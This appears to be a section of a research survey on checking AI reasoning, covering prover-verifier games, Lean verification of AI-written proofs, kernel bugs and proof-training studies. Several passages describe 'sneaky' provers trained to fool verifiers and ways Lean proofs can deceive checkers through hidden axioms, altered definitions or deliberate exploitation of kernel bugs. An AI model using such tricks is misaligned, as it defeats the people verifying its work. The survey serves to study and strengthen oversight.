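A developer can also try to make proofs easier to check instead of improving the checker. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call solutions legible if people accept the correct ones and reject similar-looking wrong ones. They first showed how training can make solutions less legible. They took a model from the GPT-4 family that had learned from human-written derivations and trained it further by reinforcement learning on school arithmetic, with a reward that depended only on the final answer.

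The model's answers improved, but its solutions became longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. The reward gave the model almost no reason to keep writing in the human style it had started with. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate, especially on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI's summary of the research, reports that the contractors made nearly twice as many errors as they had with solutions from a less heavily trained model.

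*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) later reported a smaller effect in the same direction. Training for correctness alone lowered a model-assigned legibility score by 2.1 points.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models increasingly long portions of 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models and recorded how often the small models could finish the problem correctly. More accurate models tended to produce less helpful reasoning (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked 11th for helpfulness. The pattern is loose, however, because Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were also among the most accurate and ranked first and third for helpfulness. Finishing a solution is also a different task from finding a mistake in one, although in mathematics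 and logic, how well weak models finished solutions gave some indication of how well they found mistakes.

To keep solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues trained the large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. The best-studied verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
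2. The prover receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one should write incorrect solutions that convince it.

The next verifier also trains on the sneaky solutions, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next. In the version that improved legibility most, the prover's reward is

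```
 +s   if s > 0 and the solution suits the role
 −s   if s > 0 and the solution doesn't suit the role
 −1   if s ≤ 0
```

where *s* is the verifier's score minus the average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role. A solution suits the helpful role if its answer is right and the sneaky role if its answer is wrong. A correct but unconvincing solution therefore costs a helpful prover a full point.

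OpenAI's summary includes a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The correct answer is 45. An early sneaky solution gives 36 because it contains the false equation 5 × 9 = 36, which any reader can spot. A later one multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. All of its multiplication is correct, so the reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

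As training went on, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the original model's and far more often correct. The contractors got worse at judging the sneaky solutions, but this result came from a pilot study in which they saw the rounds in order, so practice or fatigue may have affected it.

When the verifier was a tenth of its usual size, training became unstable and the prover filled its solutions with empty phrases. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool over successive rounds of training. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work at all, while a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. They can't rule out that badly chosen training settings caused these problems.

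The method labels a solution as correct whenever the final answer is right. A solution that reaches 45 through two errors that cancel out would therefore count as correct. As a result, the verifier gets no direct training in detecting wrong steps behind right answers, which are the errors that distinguished o3 from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Training for legibility also limited the gain in accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The helpful prover improved only about half as much as the model trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%.

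Kirchner and colleagues suggested that training for legibility might reduce accuracy less if one model solved the problem and another rewrote the solution for the reader. Kim and Lee built such a system by training a solver for correctness alone, then training a translator to keep the solver's answer but rewrite its work in a form that a small verifier could check. The solver got 57.0% of school arithmetic problems right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained in roughly the original way. Part of that gap may be because the last model had no room for scratch work before it wrote its proof. Kim and Lee thought that the translations became shorter and better structured, but they didn't test whether people could check them more reliably.

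*Trust but Verify* (2026) has existing models act as prover and verifier on each question, without further training. The system reports an answer or abstains depending on their exchange. The mathematical theory of interactive proofs guarantees that a weak verifier can catch a dishonest prover, but the paper acknowledges that this guarantee doesn't carry over to language models.

A translated proof like Kim and Lee's can only be a certificate, because the solver reaches its answer before the translator starts, and nobody has trained the solver to make its own work readable.

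## Proofs checked by a program

Even the strongest model grader in QEDBench let many bad proofs through. A proof assistant avoids such misjudgements by requiring a formal proof and checking that every step follows a fixed rule. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) says he uses Lean mainly for its library, Mathlib. Mathlib is a large collection of definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked, so new proofs can build on them. Taylor now verifies his own research papers with the help of AI models.

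### Charlie's proof in Lean

Charlie's puzzle looks like this as a Lean theorem:

```
theorem charlie_is_quiet (Blue Big Kind Young Quiet : Prop)
    (blue : Blue) (big : Big)
    (r1 : Blue → Kind) (r2 : Kind → Young) (r3 : Big → Young → Quiet) :
    Quiet :=
  r3 big (r2 (r1 blue))
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It introduces five propositions (`Blue` stands for "Charlie is blue"), assumes two facts and three rules, and ends with the claim, `Quiet`. The last line is the proof term. The rule `r1` takes a proof that Charlie is blue and returns a proof that he is kind, `r2` turns that proof into one that he is young, and `r3` combines the proof that he is young with `big` to prove that he is quiet.

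Programming languages commonly have types for numbers and text. Lean also treats each proposition as a type, and a proof of it as a value of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking types. The flawed argument from earlier, that Charlie is young because he is big, would be written `r2 big`. Lean rejects it because `r2` takes a proof of `Kind` and `big` is a proof of `Big`.

Lean's kernel makes this check. For longer theorems, people and models usually write commands called tactics, which other parts of Lean use to build the term. In an example from *Lean (proof assistant)*, the single tactic `grind` proves that "p and q" implies "q and p". The software that builds the term does not need to be reliable, because the kernel checks the finished term. Freer and Subramanian (2026) argue in *Lean* that this makes Lean well suited to AI-written mathematics.

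If the kernel works correctly, its acceptance of a proof guarantees that the claim follows from the stated assumptions and any axioms the proof uses, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it. A proof of a general claim covers every case. In *Lean* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created the system, describes how an AI model converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input, which no amount of testing could have shown.

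### Whether the theorem says what it should

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, about 45% of them with Lean code. It later withdrew three because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, as one would expect if formal checking catches such errors. This is weak evidence that it does, because three papers chosen at random would all lack Lean code about 17% of the time (0.55³).

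The Xena Project, a blog about Lean run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, took up the question of how far to trust the papers that did come with code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) lists four things to establish first:

1. The Lean statement matches the theorem in the paper.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves the theorem as stated.
4. The code doesn't exploit a bug in the kernel.

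The post argues that Lean code can provide strong evidence only after someone has done these checks. For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had yet done all the checks, though the post gives no reason to expect any to fail.

The post illustrates the first check with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, but nobody can prove it.

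A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately made such a mistake in stating Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Karazoupis replaced the exact equation with a subtraction that had to equal 0, so the primes 3 and 3 counted as adding up to 20 because 3 + 3 − 20 gives 0. The same pair worked for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true, but it is not Goldbach's conjecture.

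Checking that a formal statement says what was intended can take a lot of reading. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the hardest ones.

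According to Xena, the best evidence that Axiom's definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. This is good evidence against some errors, since a wrongly defined group would probably have made the classification false and therefore unprovable. It does not rule out errors like the one in Karazoupis's version of Goldbach's conjecture.

Lean code may also prove less than the accompanying paper claims. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the Lean code proved the conjecture.

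The same gap appeared in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on four-dimensional spaces that have the topology of a sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists. One is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but the papers also claim that infinitely many exist.

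Anthropic and OpenAI both released Lean versions of their November 2026 proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Readers who trust Lean's kernel don't have to follow either argument, but they need to check how the code defines VP and VNP.

### Hidden axioms and altered definitions

Even compiling the code can be difficult. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where it compiled.

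Code that compiles may still not prove what it seems to. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, presents seven tiny files that all compile. One is an honest proof that 2 + 2 = 4, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one calls 1 a prime number. The six misleading files need different checks:

| Trick | Files | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an axiom or leaving a placeholder for a missing proof | 2 | Listing the axioms that the theorem uses |
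| Skipping the kernel | 1 | Running the kernel again on the compiled result |
| Changing what the symbols or types mean | 3 | Reading the statement and its definitions |

The Lean command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a proof depends on. Ordinary Lean mathematics relies on three standard ones, so any other axiom in the list is a warning sign.

No automated check in Sonny's tests caught the altered definitions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a similar problem on an AI-written website that cites 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the site were stronger than what the files proved.

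The Lean developers recommend a tool called Comparator for checking proofs that may be dishonest (*Lean 4.32.1*, The Lean Language Reference, 2026). In *Lean Eval*, a benchmark for formal mathematics, contributors write each statement in a separate trusted file, and a solution counts only if Comparator accepts it as a proof of that statement. *SafeVerify* makes a similar comparison and also guards against extra axioms and code that tampers with Lean's record of what it has proved. Both tools prevent a model from changing the theorem, but somebody still has to state it correctly.

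### Bugs in the kernel

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a bogus AI-assisted Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1, you always reach 1. Both the official Lean kernel and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted the disproof.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that it exploited two unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to check one part of a definition. Nanoda did check that part, but the version used was a week old and had a different bug, which the expression hidden there exploited. Comparator would not have helped, as The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges.

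In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, uses the case to question the value of second checkers. He knew of no independent checker that had caught a soundness error missed by a proof assistant's own kernel. Storing complete proofs for another program to check also takes a lot of memory.

Two days later, however, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI model to look for more mistakes in the official kernel, and that nanoda caught all the ones he found. A second checker therefore does help, provided it is up to date and has different bugs.

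But that protection is weaker against a model searching for anything the checkers will accept. Two programs with unrelated bugs will rarely fail on the same proof if it was written in good faith, but a model can design a proof to exploit both bugs. Kumar's proof reached the official kernel's bug through metaprogramming, in which code constructs Lean definitions directly, and an ordinary mathematical mistake is unlikely to reach the bug that way.

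Lean has since made such attacks harder. *Lean 4.34.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) lists fixes for three kernel problems that AI testing had found. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that checks a project with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that con-leche can never accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, so con-leche isn't completely independent of the official kernel. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so checking a proof with a second kernel no longer takes much time.

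Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead people. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) exploited a fault in how Lean handles text to display check marks beside a short, nonsensical proof.

### Training a model to prove its answers

Most people who use a model want an answer to their own question, and its average accuracy doesn't tell them whether that answer is right. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, propose training models to convince a verifier of each answer. Their verifier is a fixed program, unlike the trained verifiers in prover-verifier games. It may put questions to the model before it accepts or rejects the answer, and it must meet two conditions:

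- **Completeness:** for every question, there is some prover that can always convince it of the correct answer.
- **Soundness:** for every question, no prover can convince it of a wrong answer with a probability above a small number *s*.

A model is then β-self-proving if

```
Pr[ the verifier accepts the model's answer ]  ≥  β
```

when the questions come from a given distribution. At least a share β − *s* of its answers must then be correct. This is an average over questions, but soundness holds for each question separately, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how the verifier works.

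Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The proof is a pair of multipliers, like the 4 and −5 in the earlier certificate for 252 and 198. The verifier checks the proof without interacting with the prover, and *s* is zero, so it never accepts a wrong answer. The team trained small transformers with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs. The table gives the results in percent.

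| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8 | – |
| Answers with accepted proofs | 98.8 | 60.3 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9 | 78.3 |
| Answers with accepted proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6 | 96.0 |

In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own proofs and learned from those the verifier accepted. This took four million training iterations, compared with 100,000 for imitating proofs. The intermediate steps in the last row come from Euclid's algorithm, which finds the multipliers in stages. Amit and colleagues varied how many stages they showed the models, which could also prove answers for some pairs that needed more stages than they had been shown.

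A rejected proof is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. The model in the second row failed to prove 39.7% of its answers, but only 1.2% of its answers were wrong, so about 97% of the unproved answers were correct.

Like the all-at-once version of ProofWriter, the models wrote the answer before the proof, so the answer can't have come from the written proof. The method also needs a verifier for each kind of question, and in the experiments each model learned only one task.

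### Type-checking everyday reasoning

Most everyday questions have no such verifier. *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) tries to apply Lean's principle to school arithmetic by having GPT-5 write its solution as a small typed program. To count the raspberries on a bush with 6 clusters of 20 and 67 loose ones, the program computes 6 × 20 = 120 and 120 + 67 = 187, and labels each number as a count. A checker confirms that the operations lead from the numbers in the question to the answer and that the units fit, so it rejects adding dollars to a count.

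Perrier took several solutions to each of 199 problems and chose the most common answer among those that passed. This answer was right for 69.8% of the problems under a relaxed standard and 54.3% under a strict one. The strict score was lower mainly because many problems had no solution that passed. The baseline, GPT-5 answering without written reasoning, got 19.6%. This baseline is very weak, given that the much smaller Gemma-2-9B got most questions from the same collection right in Jia and Mu's experiment.

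Under the strict standard, 91.6% of accepted solutions had the right answer, compared with 42.4% of rejected ones. Passing the check is useful evidence that an answer is right, but far weaker evidence than acceptance by Lean. Even the strict standard accepts a solution in which up to a fifth of the steps lack what they need, whereas Lean rejects a proof for a single bad step.

Type checks also miss many ordinary mistakes. They would pass the later sneaky solution about Shawna's father, which used a wrong multiplier but got the arithmetic right.

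Perrier presents a well-typed program as a certificate of faithfulness, but concedes that the model may not have used the program's steps to reach its answer. About a fifth of the certified programs also differed substantially from the reasoning the model wrote in ordinary language.

### What people can learn from a formal proof

A formal proof doesn't have to follow the written argument. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. A model that translates a proof into Lean succeeds if the result compiles, so it can repair or replace steps. The theorem is still proved in that case, but Lean hasn't confirmed the written argument.

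Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This rules out a translator that is always faithful, but an individual paper may still be easy to translate.

Experts can follow a formal proof more easily if they know the argument behind it. Xena's *FLT* (2026) traces Anthropic's Fermat proof to a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's original argument. New proofs by AI models don't come with such a human account. A commentator quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) found most of OpenAI's October papers hard to read, even for experts. But Claude produced a better-written version of one on request, so some of the difficulty may come from the writing.

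Another option for lay readers is to have a model explain a proof that a program has already verified. *ProofTeller* (Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 150 such proofs about cell biology, recipes and drones. The models had to pick the key steps, summarise the proof and write a short message for someone such as a drone pilot.

People chose key steps from all parts of a proof, while the models mostly chose steps near the conclusion. In one drone example, a human annotator told the pilot that a propeller had detached and the drone was unbalanced. A small model wrote that the drone had a damage warning because of `warningofdronedamage(d)`, which repeats a late step of the proof and omits the cause.

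Five people rated messages from four of the models and from the human annotators. On how well the proof supported the message (higher is better), the human messages averaged 4.96 and the models' messages averaged between 3.67 and 4.44. A verified proof therefore didn't guarantee an accurate explanation, although the models tested were small or are now old.

In a 2026 follow-up with the same title, Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues checked whether the models needed the proof. They gave two models either the full proof or only the premises it used, and seven experts compared the resulting messages. The experts preferred the message based on the proof in 82.5% of drone cases but only 17.5% of biology cases, where they preferred the one based on the premises in 45%. One biology message written from the premises named a specific cancer, glioblastoma, while the version written from the proof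 mentioned only "cancer models". The later steps of a proof tend to replace such details with general terms, which may explain the difference.

Even a good explanation of a formal proof would not show how the model found it. The kernel receives only the statement and the finished term. A model might have worked out `r3 big (r2 (r1 blue))` rule by rule, remembered it from a similar puzzle, or tried a thousand combinations until one passed. The term would be the same in each case, and the kernel would accept it.

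## How proof training affects generalisation in small logic tasks

Two studies from 2020 reached opposite conclusions about whether training on proofs helps a model with unfamiliar puzzles. Saha and colleagues found that PRover, which predicts an answer and a proof graph together, was more accurate on puzzles that need many reasoning steps than a model trained only on answer labels. Gontier, Reddy and colleagues had some models write a proof before the answer, but found that models that skipped the proof tended to generalise best (*Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers*, 2020).

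The most likely explanation is that mistakes in PRover's proofs can't affect its answers, while Gontier and colleagues' models had to take their own faulty proofs as input before answering. Later experiments partly support this explanation.

### PRover on deeper puzzles

Saha and colleagues trained PRover on RuleTaker questions up to a given depth and tested it on questions of every depth from 0 to 5. They compared it with Clark and colleagues' answer-only RoBERTa model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

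| Deepest training questions | Answer-only, all questions | PRover, all questions | Answer-only, deeper questions (estimate) | PRover, deeper questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.5 | 68.7 | 32 | 55 |
| 1 | 63.5 | 73.7 | 22 | 44 |
| 2 | 83.9 | 89.6 | 50 | 68 |
| 3 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 95 | 93 |

The published figures cover the whole test set, and 31% of its questions have depth 0. The last two columns estimate accuracy on questions deeper than any in training. These estimates treat every question of a depth seen in training as answered correctly, so they are too low if a model got any of those wrong.

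The biggest gain, 15 points, came from training at depth 0, but proofs at that depth consist of a single fact, so the annotations contained no inferences for PRover to learn from. A model trained on such questions can learn to call a statement false whenever it isn't in the passage. It would then get "Charlie is quiet" wrong, along with most other statements that need a rule. This may be why the answer-only model seems to have done worse than chance on deeper questions. PRover's estimated 55% is close to guessing, so proof training may have weakened the tendency to call unstated facts false without teaching the model to combine rules.

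The gain from training up to depth 2 is better evidence, because PRover's estimated accuracy on deeper questions is well above chance. The answer-only model trained up to depth 3 was already nearly perfect, so training on proofs could improve accuracy only slightly.

Saha and colleagues credit the gains to the extra supervision and to a bias towards predictions based on proofs. But Clark and colleagues had also trained their model on RACE, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, which wasn't used to train PRover. Saha and colleagues also used a single random seed for all their experiments, so the results don't show how much accuracy varies between training runs.

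PRover's proofs generalised less well than its answers. After training on problems up to depth 2, it got 89.6% of answers right but only 72.6% of proofs.

### Unfamiliar subjects and wording

PRover also did better overall on Birds-Electricity, the hand-written rules about birds and circuits, with 86.5% of answers right compared with 80.1% for the answer-only model. All of this gain came from the largest set of circuit questions, where accuracy rose from 76.7% to 84.8%. PRover did worse on three of the six parts. Two of those have only 40 questions each, and PRover got one fewer right on one and two fewer on the other. On the third, which has 624 questions, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 89.7%.

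Proof training made little difference on ParaRules, the puzzles that crowdworkers had reworded. When the training data included some of these puzzles, PRover got 98.4% of answers right and the answer-only model 98.8%.

Sun and colleagues tried a harder version, training models only on templated sentences and testing them on ParaRules. PRover got 53.6% of answers right after training on all the templated passages, but 73.6% after training on only 5% of them. The extra training may have made it rely more on the templates. PRobr, Sun and colleagues' own system, got 82.8% after training on all the passages.

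PRobr learns from the same proof annotations as PRover, but it uses the predicted proof graph as an input when predicting the answer. After training up to depth 1, PRobr got 97.7% of answers right on the full test set and PRover got 73.7%, gains of 34 and 10 points over the answer-only model. Their proofs were about equally accurate, with 63.9% exactly right for PRobr and 63.8% for PRover. How much the annotations improve answers therefore depends heavily on how the system uses them.

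PRobr needed at least one inference in its training proofs to generalise well. After training at depth 0, where proofs contain no inferences, it got 56.9% of answers right, well below PRover's 68.7%.

### Small training sets

Saha and colleagues also suggest that training on proofs can make up for a shortage of training questions. When trained on 30,000 questions instead of about 70,000, PRover still got 97.8% of answers right. The table shows their results and those of Sun and colleagues, in percent.

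| Training questions | PRover answers | PRover proofs | PRobr answers | PRobr proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (about 70,000) | 99.3 | 87.1 | 99.9 | 88.8 |
| 30,000 | 97.8 | 72.5 | 99.9 | 86.8 |
| 10,000 | 87.1 | 44.0 | 99.9 | 72.4 |
| Those on 10% of passages | 94.5 | 63.6 | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Those on 5% of passages | 80.6 | 34.0 | 99.7 | 44.2 |
| Those on 1% of passages (about 700) | 70.2 | 20.0 | 88.2 | 21.6 |

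These results don't support the suggestion, because neither group trained an answer-only model on the smaller sets. Such a model might also have reached 97.8% with 30,000 questions. Anyone deciding whether to pay for proof annotations would need that comparison.

In the table, PRobr usually scored higher than PRover when both were trained on the same small set of annotated questions. With 10,000 questions, its accuracy was 28 points higher on proofs and 13 points higher on answers. With 1% of the passages, it was 18 points higher on answers but barely higher on proofs.

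How the questions are spread across passages may also matter. PRover got more answers right after training on all the questions for 10% of the passages, roughly 7,000 questions, than after training on 10,000 questions drawn at random. If that isn't chance, asking several questions about each passage might be an easy way to improve a small dataset.

### Proofs about family relationships

Gontier and colleagues used CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about families. In one story, Natasha is Betty's granddaughter, Florence is Gregorio's sister, and Gregorio is Natasha's brother. The question is how Florence is related to Betty, and the answer is "granddaughter". Unlike RuleTaker passages, the stories don't include the rules, so a model has to learn in training that a grandson's sister is a granddaughter.

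A puzzle's level is the number of relationships in its story, and solving it takes one fewer inference than that. The Florence puzzle, for example, has level 3 and needs two inferences. Gontier and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on 300,000 puzzles at levels 2, 4 and 6, then tested them at every level from 2 to 10. Levels 3 and 5 were not in the training data but fall within its range, while levels 7 to 10 need longer proofs than any in training.

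In an early version of the experiment, models got about 99% of puzzles right at the trained levels and almost none at the others, partly because the names mostly differed between levels. Gontier and colleagues therefore replaced the names with 20 labels, so that every possible single relationship appeared in training. About half of the inference steps in the test proofs, and all the complete proofs above level 2, still did not appear in training.

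They trained separate models on four kinds of proof and a fifth model without proofs. For the Florence puzzle, the models would learn to write the following conclusions, each with the two facts that support it:

| Training | Conclusions, in the order written |
|---|---|
| Short proof | Gregorio is Betty's grandson; Florence is Betty's granddaughter |
| Short proof, reversed | Florence is Betty's granddaughter; Gregorio is Betty's grandson |
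| Long proof | Gregorio is Betty's grandson; Florence is Natasha's sister; Florence is Betty's granddaughter |
| Long proof, reversed | Florence is Betty's granddaughter; Florence is Natasha's sister; Gregorio is Betty's grandson |
| No proof | The word "none" |

A short proof includes only the inferences needed to reach the answer. A long proof goes through pairs of known facts systematically, adding whatever follows from them, until it reaches the answer. The reversed versions start with the answer and work back to the story.

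On stories written in templated sentences, the model trained without proofs tended to give the most accurate answers. Most of the other models also coped with new puzzles up to level 6, but the model trained on short forward proofs did not. All five models struggled at levels 7 to 10.

Reversed proofs generally led to better answers than forward ones, but the models wrote them correctly less often. Gontier and colleagues attribute this to where the answer appears. A reversed proof states the answer in its first step, so the model can copy it even if the later steps are wrong. A forward proof has easier opening steps because it builds up to the answer, but the answer then comes at the end, after any mistakes.

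Long proofs were easier to write correctly than short ones. Gontier and colleagues suggest that the systematic procedure used to produce long proofs makes each step more predictable. Long forward proofs also led to better answers than short forward ones.

None of the models reliably wrote valid proofs at levels missing from training, even levels 3 and 5. When crowdworkers wrote the stories in their own words, most proofs were invalid at every level, and accuracy fell steadily as the puzzles got longer.

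### When someone else supplies the proof

Gontier and colleagues then gave each model the correct proof and asked only for the answer. This reversed the result within the trained range, levels 2 to 6, where every model trained on proofs did better than the model trained without them. The proofs contained useful information, and the models had learned to use it.

The supplied proofs also helped at levels 7 to 10, but accuracy still fell as the puzzles got longer, even though the correct proof states the answer and the model only has to copy it. Gontier and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to find the answer at particular positions in the text and failed when it appeared elsewhere. This would also explain why reversed proofs were easier to use, since the position of their first step depends only on the length of the story.

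Gontier and colleagues warn that their results could give users "a false sense of explainability". They reason that because models can answer so well without a proof, a model that writes one may compute its answer separately. But in their own experiment, supplying a correct proof improved the answers, so the answers did depend on the proof's text, which suggests that the model doesn't compute them separately.

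The warning fits reversed proofs better, because the model writes the conclusion first. Once it has written "Florence is Betty's granddaughter", the remaining steps can only justify that answer, but a reader might mistake them for the derivation.

### Reconciling the two results

Neither group tested the other's design, so any explanation of the disagreement is an inference. The clearest difference is that a mistake in the proof can lead to a wrong answer in Gontier and colleagues' models, because the proof becomes part of the input to the answer. PRover's answer head never receives the proof graph, so a wrong graph does not affect the answer at test time.

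A made-up example shows how this could produce both of their findings. Suppose a model without proofs gets 80% of answers right. A proof-writing model gets 98% right after a valid proof but only 30% after an invalid one. If a share *v* of its proofs are valid, its accuracy is

```
0.98 v + 0.30 (1 − v)
```

This exceeds 80% only when *v* is above about 0.74. A model that writes valid proofs half the time would get 64% of answers right, so training would appear to have made it worse. The same model would get 98% right if it were given a correct proof every time, and would then appear much better.

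PRobr also takes a possibly faulty proof as input when it answers, yet its answers usually generalise better than PRover's, which complicates this explanation. One reason may be that PRobr's training includes faulty proofs. Sun and colleagues also trained a version to answer from the annotated graphs, then tested it with its own predicted graphs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from each version.

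| Training and test data | Learned from predicted graphs | Learned from annotated graphs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of passages, tested on RuleTaker | 88.2 | 53.4 |
| All passages, tested on RuleTaker | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| All passages, tested on Birds-Electricity | 96.3 | 86.7 |
| All passages, tested on ParaRules | 82.8 | 60.1 |

The version trained on perfect graphs did worse wherever the test was difficult. Gontier and colleagues' models also saw only correct examples in training, and then had to work from proofs they had written themselves. Some of the harm to their performance may therefore come from this mismatch rather than from writing proofs. Training them on some of their own faulty proofs, paired with the right answers, would test this.

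The studies also differ in other ways that could matter:

- **Pretraining and size.** PRover started from RoBERTa, which has 355 million parameters and had already learned from a large body of text. Gontier and colleagues' main models had about 3 million parameters and no pretraining.
- **Rules.** RuleTaker passages contain the rules, so a RuleTaker proof mostly selects and connects sentences. In CLUTRR, a model has to supply the rules from memory, which gives it another way to get a step wrong.
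- **Position.** PRover doesn't write its proof as text and so never has to find an answer in a long passage of its own output.

Size alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Gontier and colleagues found that a model with 145 million parameters, trained on short reversed proofs, did no better than their small model without proofs. When they fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model, on the crowdworkers' stories, it generally did better than the same model trained from scratch, but the benefit was negligible for short forward proofs.

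Model size may matter more for writing deep proofs when the models are larger and pretrained. *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model generalised to deeper formal proofs than a 1-billion-parameter one. This result is about proof accuracy, so it doesn't show whether learning to write proofs improves answers.

### A later test of separate answers and proofs

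*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) comes close to testing PRover's design under controlled conditions. Vompa and Tammet trained small transformers on logic puzzles written in symbols instead of English. Each training example contained a puzzle, a bare answer and a step-by-step derivation. The model could use the puzzle when producing either output, but a mask prevented it from using the derivation for the bare answer. As in PRover, training on the derivation could improve the bare answer only by changing the parts of the model used for both.

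The training puzzles had depths up to 6. The test puzzles came from a second generator, one of those that had exposed the BERT model's reliance on statistical regularities in Zhang and colleagues' work. Vompa and Tammet trained models with every combination of four design choices and averaged the effect of adding derivations:

| Test puzzles | Change in direct-answer accuracy, in percentage points |
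|---|---|
| Depth up to 6, same size as in training | +18.9 (± 8.4) |
| Depth 7 to 12, same size as in training | +5.3 (± 4.6) |
| Depth up to 6, including larger puzzles | +15.4 (± 7.7) |
| Depth 7 to 12, including larger puzzles | +0.6 (± 1.1) |

Training on derivations can therefore improve answers given without a written derivation, even on puzzles from an unfamiliar generator. But the benefit was much smaller at greater depths, where Saha and colleagues had emphasised PRover's advantage. Vompa and Tammet also found that the full benefit requires at least as many layers as the puzzle has inferences. With 128 layers, direct answers at the trained depths became about as accurate as answers given after a written derivation. At greater depths, answers were still better after a written derivation, just as writing one step at a time helped ProofWriter with proofs longer than those in training.

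In another experiment relevant to the rule-counting model, Vompa and Tammet added pairs of nearly identical puzzles with opposite answers, which reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02. For models trained only on answers, this made no clear difference at the trained depths (−0.6 points, ± 7.8). It raised direct-answer accuracy by 7.1 points (± 3.0) for models that also trained on derivations. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model that depends on shortcuts has nothing useful to learn from once the shortcuts are gone. Derivations may give it a better method to learn.

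### When writing the proof helps

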